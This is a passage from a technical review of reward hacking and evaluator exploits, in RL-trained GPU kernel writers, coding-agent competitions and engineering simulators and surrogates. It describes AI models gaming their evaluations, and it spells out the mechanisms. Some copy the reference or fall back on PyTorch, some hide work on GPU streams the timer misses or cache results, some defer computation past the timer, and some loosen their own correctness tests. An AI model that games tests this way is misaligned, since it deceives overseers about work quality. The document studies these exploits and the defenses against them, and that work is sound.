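*Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write CUDA kernels. The reward was 0.3 plus the speedup over the PyTorch reference for a correct kernel, and zero for an incorrect one. In early trials, a 7-billion-parameter model often copied the reference, which gave a speedup of 1 and so a reward of 1.3. It also wrapped broken kernels in code that fell back on PyTorch when they failed.

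A weak model learns to copy because of how the training method scores attempts. The method takes each attempt's reward, subtracts the mean reward for attempts at the same task, and divides by the standard deviation. If one of 16 attempts is a copy and the other 15 fail, the copy is almost four standard deviations above the mean, however small its reward. A model that can't yet write a correct kernel is therefore reinforced most strongly for copying.

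Baronio and colleagues switched to a more capable model with 32 billion parameters, but it still tended to rewrite only the simple operations and leave computationally heavy ones, such as convolutions, to PyTorch. They then gave zero reward to any program that contained PyTorch's neural-network functions or fallback code. They also ran each candidate before the reference, which prevented the leftover-output fault seen in the AI CUDA Engineer case. An attempt to reward partial progress had gone wrong in a similar way, because rewarding kernels for compiling produced kernels that compiled but gave wrong answers.

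*CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 82 of its model's first 250 kernels put work on extra GPU streams, where KernelBench's timer missed it. These kernels raised the overall speedup to 18x. An earlier version of the abstract gave an average speedup of 17.7x, and the current version gives an average of 3.12x and a median of 1.42x. If the other 168 kernels averaged 3.12x, the 82 faulty ones must have averaged nearly 50x.

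The model found other exploits. Some programs reduced the batch size so there was less to compute. Others saved earlier results and returned them when a new input had the same memory address. GitHub users discovered another exploit, in which the program returned an object that delayed the calculation until the correctness test, after the timer had stopped.

Li and colleagues changed the timer to wait for every stream and required the output to be an ordinary block of numbers in memory. They had a second language model inspect the code whenever a reward jumped sharply, and gave it the three most similar known exploits as examples. They also capped unusually high rewards. The cap limits how much the model being trained learns from a single very high score, but a capped exploit can still earn more than a legitimate kernel with a modest speedup. Li and colleagues warn that researchers discover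 such exploits only during training, so a list of known ones will always be incomplete.

### Correct kernels that do almost nothing

*DR. KERNEL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared training with and without a check for exploits. The model wrote kernels in Triton, a GPU language that resembles Python, and some of its programs included a kernel but never ran it. The check records which kernels run and rejects any program that runs none. The share of programs that were valid and at least as fast as PyTorch kept rising with the check, but stopped improving after about 50 training steps without it.

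In the main training run, which used the check, the proportion of hacks fell from about 20% to 3% on KernelBench's Level 2 tasks. More optimization therefore reduced this exploit once it no longer earned reward. But the 3% appears to come from the same check, so it would not include exploits the check cannot detect.

A different problem remained, which Liu and colleagues call lazy optimization. The model wrote a correct kernel for a trivial operation and left everything else to PyTorch. In one example, the new kernel accounted for 0.014% of the GPU time. The share of programs that at least matched PyTorch's speed kept rising, but the share with a speedup of 1.2x or more stalled after about 100 steps.

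The reward made lazy programs a sensible choice. A correct program earned 1 plus its speedup, with the speedup capped at 3, so a lazy program that matched PyTorch's speed earned 2 and a program with a speedup of 1.2 earned 2.2. If a failed rewrite earns nothing, attempting an ambitious rewrite for that 1.2 speedup has the higher expected reward only if it succeeds more than 91% of the time.

Liu and colleagues added a third term, the share of GPU time spent in the model's own kernels. The share was 86% in one of their better programs. A program with that share and a speedup of 1.2 would earn 3.06, and the required success rate would drop to 65%. They also discarded training examples with a share below 30%, and some of those between 30% and 40%. These changes substantially increased the proportion of programs with a speedup of at least 1.2. For the larger of their two models, it reached 25.6%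 on Level 2, but only 1.9% when the baseline was torch.compile.

The new term is also a proxy, and it can reward a slowdown. Suppose a PyTorch program takes 10 milliseconds, 8 of them in a convolution, and the model replaces the convolution with a kernel that takes 12. The program now takes 14 milliseconds, but its reward is 1 + 0.71 + 0.86 = 2.57, more than the lazy program's 2. Liu and colleagues argue that the speedup term prevents the model from gaining reward through inefficient code. The term does remove any benefit from slowing down a kernel the model has already written, but the model can still gain reward by replacing a fast library routine with a slower kernel.

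### Whether stronger models exploit more

On SpecBench, models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had smaller gaps between visible and hidden tests, but none had a gap of zero. The early trials of Kevin are consistent with this, since the smaller model copied the reference more often.

Differences in skill explain at least part of this pattern. A weak model may fail the hidden tests because it cannot build a working system. On SpecBench, weaker models produced more programs whose features failed to work together. But some exploits require skill. In the KernelBench audit, GPT-5.5 recognized that the correct answer to three tasks was always zero, which a weaker model might have missed.

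The 100-step experiment shows no clear ranking among its three models. Without retrospection, GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest hacking rate on KernelBench, at 70.5%, compared with 81.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 84.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. But it had the largest average difference between public and private improvement, and on ALE-Bench it had the highest hacking rate. A clearer test would compare weak and strong models on tasks that both can solve honestly, and count only the runs in which they exploit a fault instead.

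## Trials of better evaluators: physical limits, realistic settings and proofs

If an evaluator has faults, a longer search or more training may find them. In 2026, several groups therefore tried to build GPU kernel evaluators that are harder to fool. They compared running times with the chip's physical limits, monitored live competitions, ran kernels inside complete applications and used software to check proofs of correctness.

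### The fastest time a chip allows

A GPU cannot finish a calculation before it has moved the necessary data and done the necessary arithmetic. It can do both at once, so the minimum time is whichever takes longer:

*T*min = max(operations ÷ operations per second, bytes moved ÷ bytes per second)

KernelBench's ReLU task has an input of 4,096 by 393,216, or 1.61 billion numbers. At 4 bytes each, a kernel has to read 6.44 gigabytes and write another 6.44. Nvidia's B200 GPU moves up to 8 terabytes per second, so moving all 12.88 gigabytes takes at least 1.61 milliseconds. PyTorch took 6.97 milliseconds in the Stanford lab's measurement. Relative to that time, GPT-5.5's 374-fold speedup would mean finishing in 0.019 milliseconds, about 86 times faster than a B200 could move the data.

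Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, built an Nvidia benchmark on this idea. It has 235 problems taken from 124 AI models, and software calculates the minimum time for each. In one problem, a matrix multiplication followed by an addition, the data would take only 0.016 milliseconds to move, but the arithmetic takes 0.06, so the limit is 0.06. The score combines this limit with the time of a baseline program:

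*S* = (*T*base − *T*min) ÷ [(*T*kernel − *T*min) + (*T*base − *T*min)]

A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. If the limit is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100, a kernel that takes 75 scores 0.67.

A slow baseline can make a kernel's speedup look large, and comparing the kernel's runtime with the limit shows when this has happened. In the benchmark's results, speedup over PyTorch was almost uncorrelated with closeness to the limit (*r* = 0.10), and a kernel could be 10 times faster than PyTorch but still take more than 10 times the minimum time. The score still depends on a baseline, which Lin and colleagues keep secret and may replace with a faster one. If the baseline in the example fell to 60 microseconds, the same kernel would score 0.29 instead of 0.67.

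The researchers support the score by reporting that it has a correlation of 0.98 with how much of the gap between PyTorch and the limit a kernel closes. This is weak evidence, because the two are linked by definition when PyTorch is the baseline. A kernel that closes a share *h* of the gap always scores 1 ÷ (2 − *h*). The median score of the researchers' own AI agents was 0.732, which means a typical kernel closed about 63% of the gap.

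A physical limit catches only impossibly fast results. A faulty ReLU kernel that skipped half the rows and finished in 3.5 milliseconds instead of 7 would still be well above the minimum of 1.61. The calculated limit can also be too high, because the software uses the sizes of the inputs but not their values. For a diagonal matrix, it would presumably count all the multiplications by zero, and a correct kernel that skipped them could beat the limit. Lin and colleagues therefore treat a result below the limit as a reason to inspect both the kernel and the calculation.

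Large searches already rely on this check. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) lists a three-week project in which Nvidia and the software company Cursor ran AI agents on all 235 problems with 27 B200 GPUs. The only safeguard it lists for the project is the benchmark's rule against results that break the limit.

### Why Nvidia's evaluator rejected one submission in seven

Lin and colleagues used AI agents to write fast baselines for the benchmark. The evaluator rejected 589 of the agents' submissions, or 14.5%. The table describes each of the most common reasons by the measurement assumption that failed.

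| Assumption that failed | Rejected submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel calculates with the required precision | 259 | 6.4% |
| The timing functions report the true time | 134 | 3.3% |
| The timer covers all the work | 100 | 2.5% |
| Every timed run repeats the calculation | 67 | 1.6% |

The speedups in the largest category are real, because a kernel finishes sooner when it calculates with 16-bit numbers instead of the 32-bit ones the task calls for. Some users would accept the less accurate result, and the evaluator permits lower precision when the output meets a tight tolerance. Comparing runtimes with the physical limit often doesn't reveal this shortcut, because most kernels are slow enough to gain speed without reaching the minimum possible runtime.

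The 14.5% comes from one system of agents and includes only what the checks detected. The checks are runtime tests and a language model that reads the code, and the researchers do not report how often either is wrong. People also review any kernel before it becomes a baseline, because new exploits sometimes appear. Before releasing the benchmark, the team ran an agent on every candidate problem and removed the problems whose definitions contained loopholes.

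A limit is also of little use if the evaluator times the wrong program. *CANN Bench* (2026), a similar benchmark for Huawei's Ascend chips, requires that the submitted kernel be the code under test and run on the intended chip, and that the evaluator check every output and keep control of the measurement. It restricts submissions that use several streams, because the timing software cannot yet track them reliably.

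### Monitoring live competitions

*KernelBot* is an online platform where people compete to write fast GPU code, some of them with AI agents. Its evaluation code is public, which makes faults easier to find. *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, by Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, describes KernelGuard, a monitor they added to three competitions for AMD chips. It applies rules written by experts, checks for physically impossible run times and uses a language model to examine submissions. The model's most confident findings become new rules, which take much less computing power than running the model.

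Before the monitor was in place, 4,889 of 141,800 submissions (3.45%) were hacks. Afterward, 152 of 40,998 (0.37%) were. The two periods together lasted 32 days.

With this many submissions, a ninefold drop is unlikely to be due to chance, although one persistent agent can account for many submissions. It is less clear how much cheating declined. Some participants may have given up because exploits no longer earned a high rank, which would be a real success for the monitor. Others may have switched to exploits that the monitor does not detect. The rate could also have fallen without the monitor, for example if participants tried most of their exploits early in a competition.

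If the detector is also used to count hacks, a change in its accuracy can look like a change in behavior. Suppose it recognized 90% of hacks in the first period but only 10% in the second, because participants had changed their methods. The true rates would then be almost the same, at 3.8% and 3.7%. This is an extreme case, but the two published rates cannot rule it out. The count also depends on the detector's settings. *KernelGuard*, SinatrasC's documentation for the rule-based software, describes adjustable thresholds and a strict mode that catches more hacks.

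False alarms also add to the count. The blog post *When the AI Safety Net Catches the Wrong Fish* reports false alarms by the AI judge in a METR kernel-writing challenge. If a detector's rules became more precise between two periods, the measured rate would fall even if nobody changed their behavior.

An independent check would settle much of this. Experts could read 300 random submissions from each period without knowing which ones the monitor had flagged. They would expect to find about 10 hacks in 300 submissions if the true rate were 3.45%, and about one if it were 0.37%. Organizers could also run two competitions at the same time, one with the monitor and one without, to separate its effect from changes over time.

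### Testing kernels inside the full application

*RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests kernels in the software that would use them. Its 31 tasks come from changes that developers made to the open-source AI frameworks PyTorch, vLLM and SGLang. An agent receives a description of the change and writes the kernel in Triton. The kernel must first pass the project's own unit tests, which check it in isolation. The evaluator then runs a complete language model with the new kernel and measures the model's accuracy on a standard benchmark, the delay before its first word and the time for each later one. To succeed, the kernel must preserve accuracy and reach at least 98% of the speed of the human developer's version on both timings.

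Five model configurations from late 2025 and early 2026 produced kernels that passed all the unit tests in 43.23% of attempts but succeeded in the full application in only 18.71%, so more than half of the kernels that passed the tests failed in the application.

Most of these failures are ordinary engineering problems rather than exploits. One kernel added partial results in an order that varied between runs and rounded them differently from the human-written version. Each error was tiny, and the kernel passed every unit test, but the errors accumulated over dozens of layers and thousands of generated words until the model did worse on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The acceptable error depends on the model and the length of its answers, so no single tolerance could have shown whether the kernel was accurate enough.

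The accuracy test may be too strict. Huang and colleagues count a kernel as preserving accuracy only if the benchmark score does not decline, and only 47.65% of the kernels that passed the unit tests met this standard. Harmless rounding differences can change a few answers in either direction, so unless the test allows a margin, a kernel as accurate as the human's would fail almost half the time.

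The speed test, by contrast, can miss a slow kernel. If a kernel accounts for 5% of the application's running time, it could take 41% longer than the human's version and still meet the 98% standard. This does little harm to the application, but it makes the test a poor measure of such a kernel's quality.

Huang and colleagues argue that this setup also resists exploits. A separate program measures the time from sending a request to receiving the answer, so the measurement includes work that a timer inside the kernel's process might miss. Later steps use the kernel's output immediately, so an old or incomplete result would probably spoil the model's answers. The argument is convincing for these cases, but the researchers did not test it by submitting known exploits. A kernel could also overfit to the particular models and requests in the test.

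### Writing down what a kernel must compute

Some disputes about correctness arise because nobody has stated what the kernel should do. For example, two kernels may both support 8-bit inputs, but one keeps its running totals in 16-bit numbers and the other in 32-bit numbers. *Kernel Contracts* (Veit, 2026) proposes a written specification with eight parts: an identifier, the operations covered, the inputs covered, the required output, the acceptable error, the reference that defines the right answer, the method for measuring compliance and a description of what a violation looks like.

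The most useful requirement is a calibration test. Each contract needs a good kernel and a bad one that passes ordinary tests, and the measurement must tell them apart. Using an all-zero softmax kernel as the bad example for KernelBench would have exposed the excessive tolerance. Veit also requires engineers to derive the tolerance from the number format and the operation, because an existing kernel would automatically pass if the tolerance were copied from its own error.

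Veit provides a checker for one operation, matrix multiplication. The checker tests whether *C* = *AB* without repeating the multiplication by choosing a random vector *x* and comparing *A*(*Bx*) with *Cx*. For matrices with *n* rows and columns, this takes about 3*n*² multiplications instead of *n*³. With ten random vectors on an Nvidia H100, the check added 0.48% to the running time for *n* = 32,768, but 185% for *n* = 1,024. When a single entry was wrong, the check found every error at least 1.5 times as large as its detection threshold, but none at half the threshold.

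A contract also cannot reject a correct answer to a badly chosen task. Veit argues that testing kernels on other input sizes would have exposed the false speedups in the AI CUDA Engineer case. Such tests would catch kernels that work only at the tested size, but not the two kernels that Lange and colleagues printed, because their outputs are correct.

### Kernels with machine-checked proofs

A proof can cover all inputs, not only the ones tested. *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels* (Martínez and Sorensen, 2026), a workshop paper at the programming-languages conference PLDI, presents verified kernels for all 100 Level 1 tasks in KernelBench. AI agents using Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code and proofs in a language called Kuiper. Humans reviewed the results and helped with the harder designs.

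In Kuiper, the programmer states what must be true before and after the kernel runs and supplies facts that connect the two. For instance, a matrix multiplication kernel computes each entry of the result by adding many products in a loop. The programmer states that after *l* steps, the running total equals the sum of the first *l* products. This is true at the start, when both are zero, and each step keeps it true, so the final total is correct for every possible input. Software checks this reasoning and then translates the program into CUDA. If the check fails, the agent sees which step the software could not prove and tries again.

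The proofs address a weakness in the tests. Martínez and Sorensen found that KernelBench accepted a softmax kernel that left half its output unwritten and another that stored every value one position too far along. It also rejected a textbook matrix-vector multiplication whose output differed from PyTorch's by as much as 53.5. The two implementations added the same terms in different orders. A more careful method of addition reduced the difference to about 0.03.

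A proof establishes only what the specification requires. If the specification for softmax required only that each row add up to 1, a kernel that gave every entry the same value would satisfy it. Most of the 100 specifications require the right formula in exact arithmetic but put no bound on numerical error, so the multiplication that was off by 53.5 and its more careful replacement satisfy the same specification. A stricter group requires the exact floating-point result. The paper's main text puts 14 tasks in this group, while its appendix lists 22. For the other tasks, the proof does not rule out insufficient precision, which was the most common problem in Nvidia's benchmark.

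The guarantee also relies on a few unproved technical steps and on short unverified programs that connect the kernels to the benchmark. Martínez, Köpcke and colleagues (2026) explain in *Kuiper* that Nvidia has no official mathematical description of CUDA, so they wrote their own from the documentation. Their proofs show that the answer is right if the kernel finishes, but not that it will finish.

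The agents looked for shortcuts here too. Early on, some submitted programs that called the PyTorch reference instead of the verified kernel, and others wrote their own correctness tests with looser tolerances. Martínez and Sorensen banned these practices, searched the code for unproved assumptions and reviewed every solution by hand. This review is easier than checking each kernel line by line, because specifications are short and many kernels can share the same one.

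*ProofWright* verifies CUDA code after a language model has written it. It proved memory and thread safety for 74% of the Level 1 kernels it tested, taking about three minutes per kernel. It could prove that a kernel computes the right function only for simple operations that treat each number separately, which made up 14% of the kernels, according to Martínez and Sorensen.

None of these proofs shows that a kernel is fast. A correct program can still be slow, and a proof about its output does not cover the timer or the baseline. Martínez and Sorensen acknowledge that their 100 kernels are not yet competitive with hand-tuned CUDA. But verified code can be fast. Martínez and colleagues also verified optimized matrix multiplications that, in their measurements, were competitive with Nvidia's cuBLAS library.

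## Designs that exploit numerical errors in simulators

The correct score for a beam, a wing or a walking robot depends on equations that a computer can usually solve only approximately. A simulator approximates the solution by dividing the object into small elements or its motion into short time steps. A numerical artifact is a gain in score that comes from the grid, the time step or the solver and would vanish if the program solved the same equations exactly. A design that wins because of such an artifact is an evaluator exploit, since its score is false.

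A simulator can also be wrong because its equations do not describe the real object accurately. If an engineer leaves friction out of a gearbox model, the predicted efficiency will be too high. This is a modeling error rather than a numerical one, because an exact solution of the same equations would also give too high an efficiency.

### Why a checkerboard looks stiff

The classic case comes from topology optimization, in which software searches for the stiffest way to arrange a limited amount of material. The engineer specifies a region, the loads and supports, and how much of the region the material may fill. The program divides the region into small elements, often squares, and decides which should be solid and which empty. Because all-or-nothing choices are hard to search, most programs also allow intermediate densities but penalize them. In the widely used SIMP method, an element of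 density *ρ* has *ρ*ᵖ times the stiffness of solid material, so with *p* = 3, an element at half density has only 12.5% of the stiffness.

Without precautions, topology optimization programs often return large areas of alternating solid and empty squares. *Numerical instabilities in topology optimization* (Sigmund and Petersson, 1998) recounts that researchers once thought these checkerboards were a kind of optimal microstructure. Díaz and Sigmund then compared a checkerboard's calculated stiffness with that of evenly spread material and concluded that the checkerboard's was artificially high.

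Diagonally adjacent solid squares in a checkerboard touch only at a corner. In the exact equations, a contact of zero width cannot hold them together, so the pattern has no stiffness. But the simplest square finite element describes movement using only its four corners, and its edges stay straight. Squares that share a corner must therefore move together there, and neither can distort sharply enough near the corner for them to pull apart.

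A short calculation gives the size of the error. If the whole pattern stretches evenly, the two solid squares at each corner pull with equal force in opposite directions, so the simulated pattern is in balance. Each solid square then resists as much as it would in a solid sheet, and since these squares fill half the area, the pattern appears half as stiff as the sheet. No arrangement that fills half the area can be stiffer than this in any direction. The checkerboard appears to reach this limit in every direction, while parallel bars reach it only along their length and have no stiffness in the perpendicular direction.

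With *p* = 3, a half-filled area therefore has 12.5% of the calculated stiffness of solid material if the material is evenly spread, and 50% if it forms a checkerboard. An optimizer that rearranges evenly spread material into a checkerboard quadruples the area's calculated stiffness without using more material.

### Elements and filters that prevent checkerboards

One remedy is to use elements that record movement at eight or nine points. Their edges can bend, so they capture more of the distortion near a corner. According to Sigmund and Petersson, these elements mostly prevent checkerboards, but with SIMP they do so only if *p* is small enough, below 2.29 in one example. A likely explanation is that they still give the checkerboard about 20% of the stiffness of solid material. The same material spread evenly would have 0.5²·²⁹, or 20%, of solid stiffness at *p* = 2.29 but only 12.5% at *p*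 = 3, so the checkerboard would appear stiffer at the higher value. These elements also take much more computing time.

Another option is to change the shape of the elements. Any two hexagons that touch in a honeycomb share a whole edge, so they never meet only at a corner. *HoneyTop90* (2022) optimized the same beam with squares and with hexagons, on a coarse and a finer grid and with no other safeguard. The squares produced checkerboards on both grids, while the hexagons produced none.

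A filter leaves the elements alone and changes the information that guides the search. At each step, the program calculates every element's sensitivity *s*, which is how much the structure would stiffen if that element had slightly more material. The filter replaces the sensitivity of element *k* with a weighted average over its neighborhood:

filtered *s*ₖ = Σ *H*ᵢ *ρ*ᵢ *s*ᵢ ÷ (*ρ*ₖ Σ *H*ᵢ)

The weight *H*ᵢ is a chosen radius minus the distance between elements *k* and *i*, and is zero beyond that radius. With a radius of 1.5 element widths, the element itself has 39% of the weight, its four side neighbors have 52% and its four diagonal neighbors have 9%. In a checkerboard, a solid square's side neighbors are empty and add almost nothing, so its sensitivity falls by about half. An empty square's solid side neighbors raise its sensitivity, and dividing by its own tiny density raises it further.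 The program then moves material from the solid squares to the empty ones until the pattern disappears.

This filter steers the search away from checkerboards but leaves the evaluator unchanged, so the evaluator would still overrate them. It would therefore not protect a search that uses scores alone, as most evolutionary methods do. Bourdin (2001), in *Filters in topology optimization*, analyzed a version that blurs the densities before the program calculates stiffness. With the weights above, every square in a checkerboard would have a density near 0.5 and a stiffness near 12.5%, so the pattern would lose its scoring advantage. Sigmund and Petersson had described the sensitivity filter as purely heuristic, but Bourdin proved that with blurred densities a best design exists and the calculated designs converge as the grid becomes finer. *Numerical analysis of the SIMP model for the topology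 optimization problem* (2022) proves that suitable methods of this kind prevent checkerboards from persisting on ever finer grids.

Sigmund and Petersson warn against a fourth approach, smoothing the image of the finished design, which many commercial programs did automatically. Smoothing hides any checkerboard in the image, but the reported stiffness is still calculated from the unsmoothed pattern.

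Some of the design changes that come with a finer grid are real improvements. When Sigmund and Petersson solved a beam problem with 600 elements and then with 5,400, the second design had many more thin members. Replacing a few large holes with many small ones generally makes a structure stiffer for the same amount of material, so the improvement would also appear in an exact solution. But the design keeps changing as the grid becomes finer, and its members soon become too thin to manufacture. Engineers therefore set a minimum thickness, which the radius of the filter also provides.

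### Free energy in simulated creatures

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects 32 anecdotes from more than 50 researchers who used evolutionary search. In one, Karl Sims evolved block-shaped creatures in 1994 to swim in a physics simulator. Some of them twitched small body parts very quickly, and errors in the simulation turned this into extra energy that drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

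Sims's simulator used Euler's method, which assumes that speed and force stay constant during each time step. For a weight bouncing on a spring, this multiplies the energy at every step by

1 + (*ωh*)²

where *h* is the length of the step and *ω* is the speed of the oscillation in radians per second. If *ωh* is 0.01, a full bounce takes 628 steps and the energy grows by about 6%, which an engineer might not notice. If the weight bounces ten times as fast, the same 628 steps multiply its energy by about 520. Sims's creatures were more complicated than a weight on a spring, but the formula shows why fast, small movements would be so profitable.

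Collisions were another source of energy. When two corners of a creature's body touched in a certain way, an error in the collision code threw the creature into the air. In later work on soft robots by Cheney and colleagues, the simulator used longer time steps for bodies made of fewer cells. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells, whose lowest parts sank into the ground between steps. The simulator pushed them back out, and the robots vibrated across the floor. If this push acts like a spring, sinking ten times as deep returns 100 times as much energy. The researchers raised the minimum body size, increased the damping on contact with the ground and changed how the time step was calculated.

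In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that bring aircraft to a stop when they land on a carrier. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied a force too large for the program to store, so its value rolled over to zero. The evaluator recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot and gave a perfect score.

Other failures in the collection would occur even if the simulator solved its equations exactly. Some of Sims's earlier creatures grew tall and fell over because they were scored on their average speed over ten seconds. Falling is physically correct, so the objective was at fault. In a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon, the winning design put every atom at the same point because the energy model's equations did not rule this out.

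These are first-hand reports, and several describe the exact mechanism. But the researchers contributed them because they were surprising, and nobody counted the runs in which nothing odd happened, so the collection cannot be used to estimate how often such exploits occur.

### Surrogates and the designs they overrate

A surrogate model approximates a simulator that is itself approximate. A search can exploit the surrogate's errors too, which is the extremal form of Goodhart's law. *PPAPlace*'s timing predictor showed a mild case of this.

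*Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022) tested how bad the problem is when the optimizer cannot run the simulator. Each of its eight tasks supplies a fixed set of past designs with their scores. An optimizer trains on these records and submits 128 new designs, and its result is the true score of the best one. The simplest method, naive gradient ascent, trains a neural network to predict the score. It then changes each of the 128 best recorded designs for 200 steps in whatever direction most raises the prediction.

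Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, had proposed training the network to be pessimistic about designs that such a search would find. During training, the program repeatedly starts from recorded designs and takes 50 steps uphill on the current network's predictions. The network *f* then minimizes

½ × average of (*f* − recorded score)² + *α* × (average *f* on the designs found − average *f* on the recorded designs)

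The first term makes the predictions accurate on the records. The second term lowers the predictions on the designs that the uphill search reached and raises them on the recorded designs, so that the network does not predict low values for every design. The program adjusts *α* to keep the difference between the two averages below a set limit. The final search also takes 50 steps, so it stays roughly within the region where training lowered the predictions.

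The paper proves that, under several assumptions and with a large enough *α*, the average prediction for the designs found is no higher than their average true score, though the prediction for a single winning design can still be too high.

| Design-Bench task | Best recorded design | Naive gradient ascent | Conservative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequence, 8 letters | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.973 |
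| DNA sequence, 10 letters | 0.467 | 0.657 | 0.730 |
| Drug molecule | 0.605 | 0.307 | 0.633 |
| Neural network architecture | 0.436 | 0.433 | 0.459 |
| Superconducting material | 0.400 | 0.518 | 0.439 |
| Body of a running robot | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.944 |
| Body of a walking robot | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.949 |
| Controller of a hopping robot | 1.000 | 1.035 | 2.056 |

The scores are normalized averages over eight runs. On the running robot, naive ascent started from the best recorded bodies and made them much worse, even though the predicted speed was presumably rising. Naive ascent failed to beat the best recorded design on four of the eight tasks. The conservative model beat it on all eight, though only slightly on the drug molecule and the network architecture.

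Naive ascent did well on the other four tasks, so exploitation of the surrogate is not inevitable. It clearly beat the conservative model on the superconductor task, perhaps because pessimism also keeps the search away from good designs that differ from the recorded ones. That result is tentative, because nobody made the new superconductors and the "true" score came from another learned model, whose errors a search might also exploit.

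### Surrogate errors in recent engineering studies

How much a surrogate overrates the winning design depends partly on the quantity it predicts. *ShapeBench* (Fazliani, Chawla et al., 2026) compared optimizers on 103 aerodynamic design tasks. For wing cross-sections, it checked the surrogate's predictions with the flow solver XFOIL. When the goal was low drag over several flight conditions, the surrogate's error on the winning designs was at most 2.67%. When the goal was the highest ratio of lift to drag, the error was about 9% on the best design and reached 18% on some intermediate designs. A ratio can magnify errors. If a surrogate predicts 4% too much lift and 4% too little drag, the ratio is about 8% too high.

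Errors also grow where the training data are sparse. *Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design*, the study of power-electronics modules, trained its surrogate on 48 simulated designs, then simulated 13 designs chosen by the optimizers. The surrogate's predictions of warping were off by only 0.5% on average. But for the designs with the lowest predicted stress in the ceramic layer, the surrogate predicted roughly 9.6 megapascals, while the simulator calculated about 13. The predicted stress was lower than any in the original simulations, where the minimum was 10.55 megapascals.

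In that study, a held-out test gave some warning, because the stress predictions were also poor on ordinary designs. There was no such warning in *HFORD* (2026), a study on designing tiny inductors for millimeter-wave chips, because the surrogate was accurate on held-out designs. The optimizer found a design that appeared to meet the target almost exactly, but when the researchers solved the electromagnetic equations for it, its performance peak had shifted far enough to miss the target. They call this the "optimization illusion".

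*Physics-Informed Uncertainty Enables Reliable AI-driven Design* (2026) compared the final designs from the same search run with a surrogate and with the accurate solver. The surrogate led to much worse designs for devices meant to block a band of frequencies, but the two searches did about equally well for devices meant to pass a band. The paper suggests that band-passing designs are more common in the design space, so the surrogate was trained on more of them.

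The usual remedy is to run the simulator on the design the surrogate predicts is best and add the result to the training data. *Deep Learning-Accelerated Surrogate Optimization for High-Dimensional Well Control in Stress-Sensitive Reservoirs* (2026) adds the result whenever the prediction and the simulation differ by more than a set tolerance. It can also use the surrogate's best design as the starting point for a search with the full simulator, so the surrogate saves time but the simulator determines the final design.

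In the power-module study, adding the 13 checked designs to the surrogate's training data cut its error on the lowest-stress designs from 26% to about 10%. Another round barely reduced the error, and no checked design beat the original record for stress. Refining the grid from 23,000 to 61,000 elements then revealed errors in the simulator itself. The ceramic stress in four designs changed by between −16% and +15%, while the warping changed by at most 0.03%. The surrogate's remaining 10% error is smaller than some of these changes, so more training on the coarse simulations could mainly train the surrogate to reproduce the simulator's numerical errors.

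### Solving the winning design again

The standard test for a numerical artifact is to keep the design fixed and simulate it again on finer grids or with shorter time steps. The engineer should do the same for the baseline, because its score also contains numerical error. The engineer should not rerun the optimizer on the finer grid, because it could find a new artifact there, such as a checkerboard with smaller squares.

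The numbers in the following table are invented. They show how far a bracket bends under a fixed load, in millimeters, so lower is better. The gain is the reduction relative to the existing bracket on the same grid.

| Element size | Existing bracket | Design A | Design B | Gain of A | Gain of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 mm | 0.960 | 0.860 | 0.800 | 10.4% | 16.7% |
| 2 mm | 0.990 | 0.890 | 0.930 | 10.1% | 6.1% |
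| 1 mm | 0.998 | 0.898 | 1.010 | 10.0% | −1.2% |
| 0.5 mm | 0.999 | 0.899 | 1.060 | 10.0% | −6.1% |

An optimizer using the coarsest grid would choose design B, but B's advantage shrinks with each refinement and then becomes a loss, while A's gain settles at 10%. The changes from one grid to the next also help predict the exact answer. A's bending changes by 0.030, then 0.008, then 0.001, so further refinement should change it little. B's changes by 0.130, 0.080 and 0.050, each about 62% of the one before. If that pattern continued, B would eventually bend about 1.14 millimeters, 14% more than the existing bracket.

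*Regularization of topology optimization problem by the FEM a posteriori error estimator* (2017) took a checkerboard design made with 8,192 elements and refined the grid four times, to about 2.1 million elements. The objective kept getting worse, and the estimated error hardly changed. An engineer can distrust such a design before the objective settles, because its apparent gain keeps shrinking as the grid is refined.

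Some scores never converge as the grid is refined, even for a sound design. At a perfectly sharp inner corner, for example, the exact equations often give infinite stress, so the calculated peak keeps rising. The power-module study therefore averaged the stress over a small region near each corner. Its four refined designs show that even an averaged stress can depend heavily on the grid.

For simulated motion, the equivalent test is to shorten the time step. For the fast-bouncing weight, halving the step reduces the false increase in energy from a factor of 520 to about 23 over the same period. An independent solver is a useful second check because it can expose programming errors that refinement would not fix, such as the overflow in Feldt's simulator. It helps less if both solvers use the same kind of element, since two programs that use simple square elements would both overestimate the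 stiffness of a checkerboard.

Halving the element size in three dimensions produces eight times as many elements, and a simulation of motion often needs shorter time steps as well. Running the finer simulation on every candidate would take too long, but running it on a few finalists is usually practical. The computing time varies enormously between fields. In ShapeBench, checking a wing section with XFOIL takes half a second, while a full simulation of a delta wing takes about 450 processor-hours.

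Every optimizer that Fazliani and colleagues ran on a passenger car found a shape for which the surrogate model predicted very low drag, and the winning cars had visibly drooping rear ends. The surrogate's training data came from 12,000 simulations made under a restricted software license, so the researchers could not simulate the new shapes to check the predictions. They describe the result as likely exploitation of the surrogate, but also call such low-slung shapes aerodynamically favorable. The low drag may therefore be partly real, in which case the main fault was a missing limit on ground clearance.

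## Deployed controllers: writing objectives and limits for industrial plants

A missing limit, like the one on ground clearance in the car study, matters more in a working plant, where a controller changes the settings of real equipment every few minutes. The controller may achieve a real, metered energy saving by letting rooms get too warm or wearing out a compressor, unless someone has ruled that out.

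### From a plant's purpose to a reward

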